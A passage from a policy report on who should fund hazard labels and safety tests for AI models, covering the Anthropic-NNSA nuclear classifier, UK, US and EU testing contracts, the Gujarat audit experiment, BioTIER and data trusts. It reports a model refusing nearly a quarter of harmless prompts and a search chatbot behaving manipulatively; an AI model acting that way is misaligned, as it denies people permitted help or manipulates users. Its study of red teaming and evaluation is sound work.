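Getting the money to annotators is harder, because the developer's contract is with the vendor. OpenAI left pay and counselling to Sama and, if the annotators' accounts are right, was mistaken about what they were getting. To avoid this, a developer could write each item in the table into its contracts and check that annotators receive it. Without such terms, a growing share of what the developer pays may stay with the vendor. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to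 56% by 2030. At the higher margin, a developer would have to pay about $91 for $40 to reach the annotator.

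## The view that governments should pay

For some hazards, even a developer with a generous budget can't buy the labels it needs. The people best able to judge whether an answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon mostly work for governments, and secrecy laws stop them from selling what they know. The case for public funding is strongest for these hazards. The broader argument is that taxpayers should pay for hazard labels in general, as they do for coastguards and disease surveillance.

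### Why the state

If a chatbot refuses to help someone make a pathogen, the people who benefit most are those who would otherwise have fallen ill. Nobody can identify them or charge them, so governments usually fund this kind of protection through taxes. The developer also benefits, because it avoids a scandal and perhaps a lawsuit. But a pandemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for, so the developer has a reason to spend less on prevention than the public would want.

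This argument is weaker when the person at risk is a customer. If ChatGPT gives a bad reply to someone in crisis, OpenAI may lose a user or face a claim in court, so it already bears some of the cost of getting such cases wrong.

A separate argument is that the law restricts the information and material that some labelling requires. An annotator can't label an answer about nuclear weapons design without knowing which details matter, and in the United States the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts that information to people with clearance. A developer could hire a retired weapons physicist, but the physicist could not lawfully explain to colleagues why one answer was more dangerous than another. Even the instructions for annotators might be secret. Images of child sexual abuse, which ended Sama's work for OpenAI, raise a similar problem because most countries make it a crime for a private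 company to collect them.

In these cases the government has to do some of the judging or authorise someone else to do it. Who should pay is a separate question, because the government can charge for its experts' time.

### Building the nuclear classifier

The best-documented example is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment before. There, officials could ask about things they would never type into a public website.

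After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. This let people without access to the secrets apply some of the judgement of people who had it, although the list presumably left out details that would have made it more precise.

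Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and needed labelled examples to test it. Real ones were unavailable because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took some example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, some concerning and some benign (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the prompts had been sorted correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their checks and repeated the cycle.

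Checking the prompts was probably the cheapest part. If an official spent five minutes on each of 300 prompts, at the illustrative expert rate of $150 an hour, one round would cost $3,750. Anthropic wrote the hazardous prompts itself, so it did not have to pay for a search. The scarce inputs were the officials' knowledge, the secure computers and the year of red teaming that produced the list.

### How well it works

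Anthropic reported that in the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed hazards, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful:

share of harmful prompts = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

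Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were therefore harmful, and a set of about 300 would have contained only about 80 benign ones. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 benign prompts could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

That matters because almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons to a chatbot is harmless. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a rate the test could not rule out. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

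The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic began running it on some of Claude's real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing current affairs. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, which gives more context by summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but those prompts were written to be concerning, and Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

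Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, has a more basic objection. According to the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

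Anthropic answers that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. A capable model might also work out or put together something dangerous from public physics, without having seen a secret. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to doubt that the classifier has already stopped anyone from building a bomb. It is a weaker objection to using the classifier to detect worrying users, because someone who keeps asking Claude how to make a weapon is worth noticing even if Claude can't help. NNSA's red teaming should have shown how much Claude knew, but Anthropic's account doesn't include those findings.

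### Who paid for the classifier

Anthropic's account gives no costs either, so how the two organisations divided them has to be inferred from who did the work. NNSA staff did the red teaming, wrote the list and checked the results, presumably on their government salaries. Anthropic built the classifier, generated the prompts and runs the tool. The Department of Energy requested $2.39 billion for 2027 for the budget account that funds NNSA's work against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a few officials' time would be a very small share of that.

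Both sides helped commission the labels, and Anthropic ended up with the list and the classifier. The company said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own versions with NNSA. The public contribution looks less like a gift to one company as more developers do so.

### What governments buy from contractors

Governments also buy hazard judgements from outside experts, so far in small amounts. In the clearest example, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a £950,000 contract with Deloitte in February 2025 for the department's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte was to write chemistry and biology questions, draw up marking schemes, and supply experts to answer the questions and grade answers. An expert's grade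 of a model's answer on a dangerous subject is very close to a hazard label.

Even this contract covered work other than labelling, including support for uplift studies, which are experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. DSIT expected about 9% of the work to go to subcontractors for laboratory studies.

The Deloitte contract is worth about 1.4% of one year of the institute's budget, which DSIT (2025) put at £66 million for 2025/26, with £60 million a year planned from then until 2029/30. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* lists a £5 million contract for research and tests on cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and a DSIT (2025) contract notice lists £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Many such tests run automatically, and the notices don't specify how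 much human judgement they involve.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, along with £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, so its budget shouldn't count as spending on labels.

The US government has a looser arrangement. In August 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose five suppliers of chemical and biological tests for AI models, with a combined spending limit of $3 million. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) names them as Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, Signature Science and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. NIST agreed terms with all five but did not commit to spending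 the money. SecureBio had received one order, for $331,800, when Federal Compass's *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* recorded its contract.

SecureBio did this work for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main US government body for testing AI models. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

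### The European tender

The EU's AI Office has put its testing work into one tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four of the six lots cover risks named in the EU's code of practice, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a fifth covers wider social risks. The sixth is for software and computing support for testing AI agents. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

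The CBRN lot went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research and red teaming. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work. The group will hold workshops to define how an AI model might help someone cause harm and when the risk becomes too high, then develop tests for those scenarios. It will also red team models and brief officials on new dangers.

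SecureBio (2026) will use human judgement at several points. It will measure how well human experts do on the tests, so officials can compare a model's score with a specialist's. It will also adapt its existing tests, including one on practical virology, and write new ones to fill gaps.

Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the newly developed tools will be "private to the Commission". EU taxpayers therefore pay for tests that the Commission orders and keeps. Keeping the tests private makes them harder to game, whereas Waymo's public marking scheme soon became a training target for a driving model built outside Waymo. But developers can't use the private tests to make their models safer, and will still have to buy their own labels for training.

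The table separates the purchases closest to hazard labelling from the wider spending on tests.

| Public body | Closest to hazard labelling | Wider testing budget |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £950,000 for expert questions, answers and grading | £66 million in 2025/26 |
| US CAISI | Up to $3 million for chemical and biological tests | $10 million in fiscal 2026 |
| EU AI Office | The CBRN lot, one of six | €9.08 million for the whole tender |

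Even if the whole EU tender counted as labelling, the public purchases closest to labelling would total roughly $15 million. Model developers paid Mercor that much about every five days in the first half of 2026. Little of that money may have gone to rare hazards, but the comparison shows that public budgets are far too small to take over the job.

### Asking the public to help

Governments can also pay for red teaming by ordinary people. In August 2023 the White House backed an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave. A government could hold such events regularly, pay participants for their time and publish the findings.

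This would suit hazards that most people can recognise, such as threats or encouragement to self-harm. It would also bring in people with languages and experiences that a developer's team may lack. But a crowd can't judge a virology protocol, and teaching it to do so would itself be hazardous.

### Is it a subsidy to rich companies?

The most obvious objection is that AI companies can afford their own labels. If the state paid clinicians to read ChatGPT messages for signs of psychosis, it would mostly replace money OpenAI could spend itself, and OpenAI would keep the revenue from a safer product.

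The objection is weaker where the developer gets nothing it can use. The Commission's private tests save developers no money, because those covered by the AI Act must still evaluate their own models. Paying for these tests is more like paying for tax inspectors. NNSA's list of indicators is an intermediate case. It helped Anthropic, but no vendor could lawfully have sold the company an equivalent, so public money did not replace private money. A reasonable rule would be for governments to supply judgements that developers can't buy, and to offer them to every developer able to keep them secure.

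### Delays, politics and duplication

Governments buy things slowly. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, has said that the agency can't keep up with AI on a procurement cycle of five to seven years, as FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reported. Smaller contracts move faster but still take months. DSIT advertised its chemistry and biology work in August 2024, according to its *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), and took six months to sign a contract that was planned to last 12. In the EU, bids were due in August 2025, and FAR.AI announced its win the following February.

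NIST's arrangement partly solves the problem of delay. Once NIST had agreed terms with its five suppliers, it could place orders without a new open competition, and SecureBio's order took effect about two months later. Delay also matters less for labels that go out of date slowly, such as those about nuclear weapons physics, than for labels about jailbreaks, since people invent new jailbreaks all the time.

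Hiring is slow because of pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, made a similar complaint about national regulators in Europe and added that "most member states are almost broke", according to the Future of Life Institute.

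A political dispute unrelated to safety testing can put the work at risk. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The dispute was over military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement, and the Pentagon wanted no such restrictions. The following week, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

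Anthropic can run the classifier without the government. But NNSA staff can't red team Claude if they are not allowed to use it, and an old list of indicators may not suit a new model. If only one agency can make a particular judgement, a dispute between its government and a developer may leave the developer unable to get that judgement anywhere else. Legislation requiring the agency to test every leading model would help, because officials could not then stop testing one company's models so easily.

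Duplication is a milder problem. Britain, the United States and the EU are all paying for chemical and biological tests, and some of the money goes to the same organisations. SecureBio works for both the EU and the US, and Deloitte firms won contracts in both Britain and the US. Some repetition is useful, since a developer that has learned to pass one government's tests may fail another's. There is less reason to pay experts three times to measure how well a trained virologist does on similar questions. SecureBio plans to adapt its existing tests for the Commission, which should avoid some of that expense.

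### Sending developers the bill

A government can commission the work and still make developers pay for it. For example, Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The commission charges about $300 an hour for work on a particular company's application or plant, and covers most of its other costs through annual fees, which come to about $5 million for each power reactor.

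The same two charges would suit hazard labels:

fee = (hourly rate × hours spent on the developer's model) + (developer's share × annual cost of shared labels)

Suppose officials and their contractors spend 2,000 hours testing one developer's model at $300 an hour, for a total of $600,000. If a shared stock of labels costs $20 million a year and developers split this cost in proportion to revenue, a developer with 30% of their total revenue would owe another $6 million, or $6.6 million in all.

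The hourly charge gives developers a small incentive to submit safer models for testing, since a model with many failures takes longer to examine. The annual charge pays for knowledge that benefits everyone, such as a list of nuclear risk indicators. Developers can't choose the annotators or decide which answers count as dangerous by paying either charge.

New York has already adopted a levy on AI developers. Its RAISE Act, a safety law for the most capable models, requires large developers to pay "pro rata assessments" towards the office that will oversee them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so start-ups are exempt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act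 for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The published descriptions don't mention setting aside any of the levy for labelling, but a legislature could fund labelling the same way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have promised £200 million in credits for using their models as a voluntary contribution to Britain's biosecurity plans, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Credits are a poor substitute for a fee because they probably cost the companies less than their face value, they can't pay a virologist's salary, and they encourage the government to rely on the products of companies it is supposed to test.

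Fees address the complaint about subsidies but leave other problems. Congress still decides each year how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may spend, so an agency funded by fees can still lose its budget in a political dispute. Fees may also make an agency too eager to please the companies that pay them. Critics have long said this of the Food and Drug Administration, which has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992 and agrees to deadlines in return. Its reviews did become much faster, which somewhat eases the concern that government is slow.

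Developers might have to pay separate fees to Washington, Brussels, London and Albany for similar tests. Governments could prevent this by accepting one another's results, at least for hazards that are the same everywhere. They would find it harder to collect fees from a foreign developer that releases an open-weight model and has no office or sales in the country. Officials would probably want to test such a model anyway, and either taxpayers or other developers would have to cover the cost.

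## The view that independent funders should pay

An agency that depends on developers' fees may be lenient with them, and testers whom a developer hires directly have even more reason to be. One solution is for a funder that gains nothing from a good score to pay for hazard labels. This could be a charitable foundation, an insurer, or a fund that several donors contribute to and no single developer controls.

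### What a payer can influence

Suppose a developer pays virologists to find out whether its new model would help someone make a pathogen. The developer picks the topics, so it can skip the ones where it expects trouble. It also approves the instructions, so it can tell the virologists to count an answer as dangerous only if it amounts to a complete protocol. If the results are still bad, it may never publish them. None of this requires anyone to lie. The virologists also know that the developer will want more testing in a few months and can hire someone else.

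A foundation has no model to sell, so it can fund work on topics that are awkward for developers, set a stricter standard and publish the results whatever they are. At present the developer usually pays. OpenAI, for example, covered SecureBio's costs for an evaluation of GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't easily check whether SecureBio was lenient, though the payment doesn't mean it was.

The worry applies mainly to testing. A developer that trains a classifier on lenient labels gets a worse classifier, and its users will probably complain. But lenient test labels make a model look safer than it is, which may benefit the developer.

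### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the payer matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that a proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that as little as 10,000 (roughly $200) would buy a report. At those prices, some auditors were presumably making up the readings.

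The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for 233 plants, which they picked at random from 473 around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 carried on as before. For two years, each of the 233 had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random. The auditor earned a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay also depended on accuracy, which the researchers measured for each pollutant and then averaged:

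error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two sets of rules, so it did not come from using more honest firms. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

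Increasing ordinary government inspections had less effect. In a parallel trial, extra staff raised the number of inspections from about two a year to four. A preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found no significant fall in pollution.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool, higher fees and re-checks together. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. They also cite a finance study by Strobl and Xia of companies with credit ratings from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business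 at stake.

### How far the result carries over

A developer that hires its own testers is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant, and part of the remedy would be easy to copy. A regulator or foundation could keep a list of qualified testing organisations, randomly assign one to each new model, and pay it a fixed fee from a common pool.

Re-checking would be harder than it is for chimneys. Two instruments in the same chimney should give similar readings, but experts often disagree about a chatbot's reply, as OpenAI's clinicians did, so a tester who disagrees with the re-checker may still be honest. Suppose honest experts match the re-checker 75% of the time and a lenient tester 65% of the time. Someone would have to re-check about 125 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. At five minutes each and the illustrative $150 an hour,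 that would cost about $1,560, which is affordable. The direction of the disagreements would also help identify a lenient tester, who will err mostly towards "safe", while honest experts should err both ways.

AI testing also lacks the legal force behind the Gujarat audits. Plants had to undergo those audits, and the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. A foundation that finds bad results can publish them to embarrass the developer, or send them to the EU's AI Office, which can impose fines. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. An independent test that no regulator reads may therefore change little.

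The researchers raised the money for the experiment's central pool, but the plants could have paid into it themselves, provided they had no say in who audited them or what the auditors were paid. The experiment is therefore not quite an argument for charitable funding. Duflo and colleagues recommended that the regulator assign the auditors, decide how they are paid and hire outside experts for the re-checks. For AI, the fees that governments could charge developers might fund a similar pool.

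### What the money has bought so far

The best-known test of dangerous knowledge in AI models is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions about things that would help an attacker. It has 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on cyberattacks and 412 on chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at more than $200,000, or at least $48 for each of the 4,157 questions. The version in the 2024 proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, has only 3,668 questions, which raises the cost to about $55 each.

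Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They belonged to a consortium of more than 20 universities, consultancies and companies that the non-profit Center for AI Safety assembled with Scale AI, according to the center's paper *The WMDP Benchmark*. The writers first worked out the steps an attacker would take, then asked about knowledge close to those steps instead of the most dangerous details. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

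Removing sensitive material took more work. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged, had two more experts review every biology and chemistry question, and took legal advice on export controls. It removed 122 biology questions and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public set, so the milder public questions seem to be a fair substitute.

Li and colleagues acknowledge fellowships and a training programme that supported some of the researchers, but they name no funder for the $200,000, so it isn't clear that this money was independent. Scale AI, one of the organisers, sells labelling to developers. The price also looks too low to use in a budget. At $150 an hour, $48 buys 19 minutes for one person to write a question and at least two others to check it. Universities and other employers probably covered some of that time.

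*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, is better documented and closer to hazard labelling. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts for SecureBio. They sorted these into 398 that a model should refuse to answer for an ordinary user and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and be agreed on by the reviewers. Two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for the work, and several AI companies offset some of the costs. None of the funders helped choose the prompts or analyse the results, and none reviewed the manuscript before submission.

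Of 52 models from ten developers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the highest share of dangerous prompts, 96.4%, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts. On one dangerous topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret, most models answered every question. Four models were retested on 2 July 2026, some weeks after their first test. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%.

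A developer paying for its own test would have little reason to publish a comparison like this. But some companies helped pay for *BioTIER*, which suggests that companies' funding does less harm when it is combined with other funding and gives them no control.

Philanthropic money has also helped pay for tests of whether chatbots make people more dangerous in practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. About half could use chatbots and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. However, the chatbot group tended to get further through the steps, and so few people finished that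 the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, paid for the trial. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. They attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total across all participants. Even at an illustrative $15 an hour, their time would have cost about $340,000, not counting the laboratory and its staff. The published accounts of the trial and of *BioTIER* don't give rates of pay.

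### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which dates from October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the donors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Some of the philanthropic donors have ties to the industry. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, used to run Google.

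The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, administered the fund independently at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over. The companies' own association now manages a fund that pays people to test those companies' models. No single developer controls the fund, but developers as a group are much closer to its decisions than they were.

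In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Recipients included SecureBio and FAR.AI, which both also work for the EU. However, most of the projects are technical research or automated testing and may involve little labelling.

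Earlier grants paid for more human judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes both a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with original photographs. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a separate foundation grant of $37,000 towards measuring how well human experts do on the virology test.

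The forum's part in the laboratory trial shows how a funder can still have influence over work it doesn't run. A ten-member advisory board, with one representative each from the forum and Sentinel Bio, had to authorise publication. Hong and colleagues say funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers had also registered their plans publicly in advance, so nobody could have suppressed the trial unnoticed. But the main result was reassuring for developers, so it doesn't show how the board would have handled an alarming one.

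### Insurers

Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate labels, because they pay when a system they cover hurts someone. American car insurers already fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. They could pay for labels of difficult road scenes for the same reason. No insurer is among the AI Safety Fund's named donors.

The weakness is that insurance policies have limits. If a set of labels lowers the yearly chance of an accident by Δp, the insurer's expected saving is

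saving = Δp × min(L, K)

where L is the damage from the accident and K is the most the policy will pay. Take labels that cut the chance by one percentage point and a policy with a limit of $50 million. For a $20 million accident, the labels save the insurer $200,000 a year, which is all of the expected benefit. For a $10 billion disaster they save the insurer $500,000 a year, while the total expected benefit is $100 million. Insurers are therefore plausible payers for road hazards and poor ones for pandemics. They may also prefer to demand tests as a condition of cover, which sends the bill back to the developer.

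### Small budgets and borrowed access

The sums are tiny by the industry's standards. The AI Safety Fund has raised about as much in total since 2023 as model developers paid Mercor every three days in the first half of 2026. Grants also end, and the organisation that distributes them may close, as Meridian did.

Tests need far fewer labels than training, however, so a small budget goes further. The $200,000 for the weapons benchmark is about what developers spend at Mercor in an hour and a half. Longer grants also help. SecureBio's multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving lets it plan ahead and hire. SecureBio has also begun licensing its tests to leading developers, which makes its income steadier but makes the companies it tests its customers again.

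Access to models is a harder problem. Participants in the laboratory trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped with the study. A developer that dislikes a project can decline to help. Testers don't need the developer's help to question a model that anyone can use, which is how *BioTIER* could cover ten developers. But they need the developer's permission to examine a model before release or to search its user traffic, so independent funding works best alongside a law that gives testers access.

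### Whose hazards get labelled

Foundations have their own priorities. The projects described here mostly concern weapons and cyberattacks, and *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, a 2026 call for grant applications, is about preventing and responding to engineered biological threats. The same donors are unlikely to be interested in road hazards, such as a scooter falling into the road. This matters less if others pay for the hazards that foundations neglect. Carmakers already have to worry about losing customers and being sued, so road hazards need charity less than pandemics do.

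Reliance on a few specialists is harder to defend. SecureBio's staff helped write the weapons benchmark, built the virology test and *BioTIER*, and advised on the laboratory trial. They may well be the best people for the job, but if they are wrong about which biology is dangerous, the same mistake could run through several tests that look independent. A foundation could guard against this by paying a rival group to label a sample of the same prompts without seeing SecureBio's answers.

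### When models outgrow the tests

Models have improved so quickly that some of these tests are no longer very informative. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the virology test. In the paper's own study, novices using AI models outscored experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, and the models alone often scored even higher. A few participants also found questions from two public sets online, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

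Tests of refusal should stay useful for longer than tests of knowledge, because a model doesn't become more likely to refuse just by learning more biology. A developer could still train on the prompts, so SecureBio restricts access to *BioTIER* and has held back some prompts to detect such training. Experts could also judge long written answers, which reveal more than multiple-choice scores.

That means paying for testing again with every new model. A computer can mark the weapons benchmark again for almost nothing, but the bacterial prompts have no answer key, so experts have to rate the answers. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run in which 15 experts each rated about 200 to 400 of one model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how readily a user would accept them.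 That is 3,000 to 6,000 sets of ratings. If each set took five minutes at $150 an hour, testing that one model would have cost between $37,500 and $75,000. A foundation that pays only for writing the test will leave someone else, most likely the developer, to pay for the ratings every time a new model comes out.

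## The view that hazard labels should be a shared resource

When experts rate one model's answers about bacterial weapons, much of what they write would also help other developers, but the next developer will probably hire its own experts to make similar judgements. Supporters of sharing want someone to make such labels once and let many developers use them. They care about who holds the labels as much as who pays for them, because even well-funded labels help only one developer if the funder keeps them private.

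### A public data trust

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) argues that AI companies train their models on writing, art and software that the public put online, then keep most of the gains. It proposes a national data trust, a public body whose trustees would manage training data for the public. The trust would collect material from the internet and judgements from annotators, and license both to commercial developers for a share of their revenue.

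Chan and colleagues would treat data that makes AI safer differently from other data. They argue that safety is a public good, so developers are tempted to free-ride on data that improves it. One example they give is a set of human preferences about which of two answers is less harmful. A developer that takes the time to collect this data may fall behind one that doesn't. They cite Microsoft, the first major company to put a chatbot into its search engine, whose chatbot then behaved aggressively and manipulatively.

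The trust would first consult experts and a wide range of communities about which data would help everyone. It would then collect the data itself or work with organisations that could, and publish it without the conditions attached to its other holdings. Developers could then train on expensive data they had not paid for, and outsiders could check it for mistakes.

Chan and colleagues admit that the argument depends on how customers behave. If people abandon a chatbot that treats them badly, its developer has a commercial reason to buy safety data, and free-riding matters less. They suspect that people will keep using a useful product anyway, but call for more research.

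### Paying for the trust

The money would come from royalties on the revenue of models trained on the trust's data. Some would support people whose work the models use, such as artists, much as Canada passes a levy on cassettes and CDs to its musicians. Some could cover the trust's own costs, so that it would not depend on the government of the day. Chan and colleagues set no royalty rate and don't say how much would go to safety data. Even a 0.1% royalty on $10 billion of revenue would raise $10 million a year, about as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023.

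Developers will pay only if they can't easily do without the trust, and at present they can copy the internet themselves. The proposal therefore needs a law that requires the trust's permission for commercial training, or a certificate that customers value, like a Fair Trade label. Some developers might also join to avoid the work and legal risk of collecting data.

The trust would then have to check that developers used its data and nothing else. It could hide secret input-output pairs in the data and later give the finished model one of the inputs. If the model returns the matching output, the developer used the trust's data, but may have used other data too. To rule that out, the developer would save copies of the model throughout training, and the trust would repeat some of the steps between copies to check that the results matched. Repeating every step would take as much computation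 as training the model again. Chan and colleagues knew of no way to sample steps that would guarantee catching a cheat, and they weren't sure the secret pairs would work either.

None of these checks would apply to the published safety data, but the royalties that pay for it would depend on them. A levy on developers, like the one in New York, would be a simpler way to pay for hazard labels because it would not require controlling access to the internet's text. The reasons for publishing safety data would still apply without the rest of the trust.

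Chan and colleagues leave the choice of trustees for later. They worry that companies might capture the board, and suggest strict conflict-of-interest rules. They also want the trust set up soon, because models are getting better at generating training data and the trust will lose bargaining power as human data becomes less important. A more serious gap is that they don't discuss whether to publish safety data that could help an attacker, such as graded answers about pathogens, though they would keep hazardous material apart from the trust's main dataset.

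Publication is only one way to share hazard labels. A group can also pay for labels and share them only among its members, or a developer can keep its labels private and give away a classifier trained on them.

### Open release

Anthropic paid for the preference data that Chan and colleagues use as their example, and published it in 2022. Its core set has about 42,000 comparisons in which annotators tried to draw harmful answers out of a model and picked the worse of two replies. The company also published 38,961 transcripts of red teaming by 324 American crowd workers.

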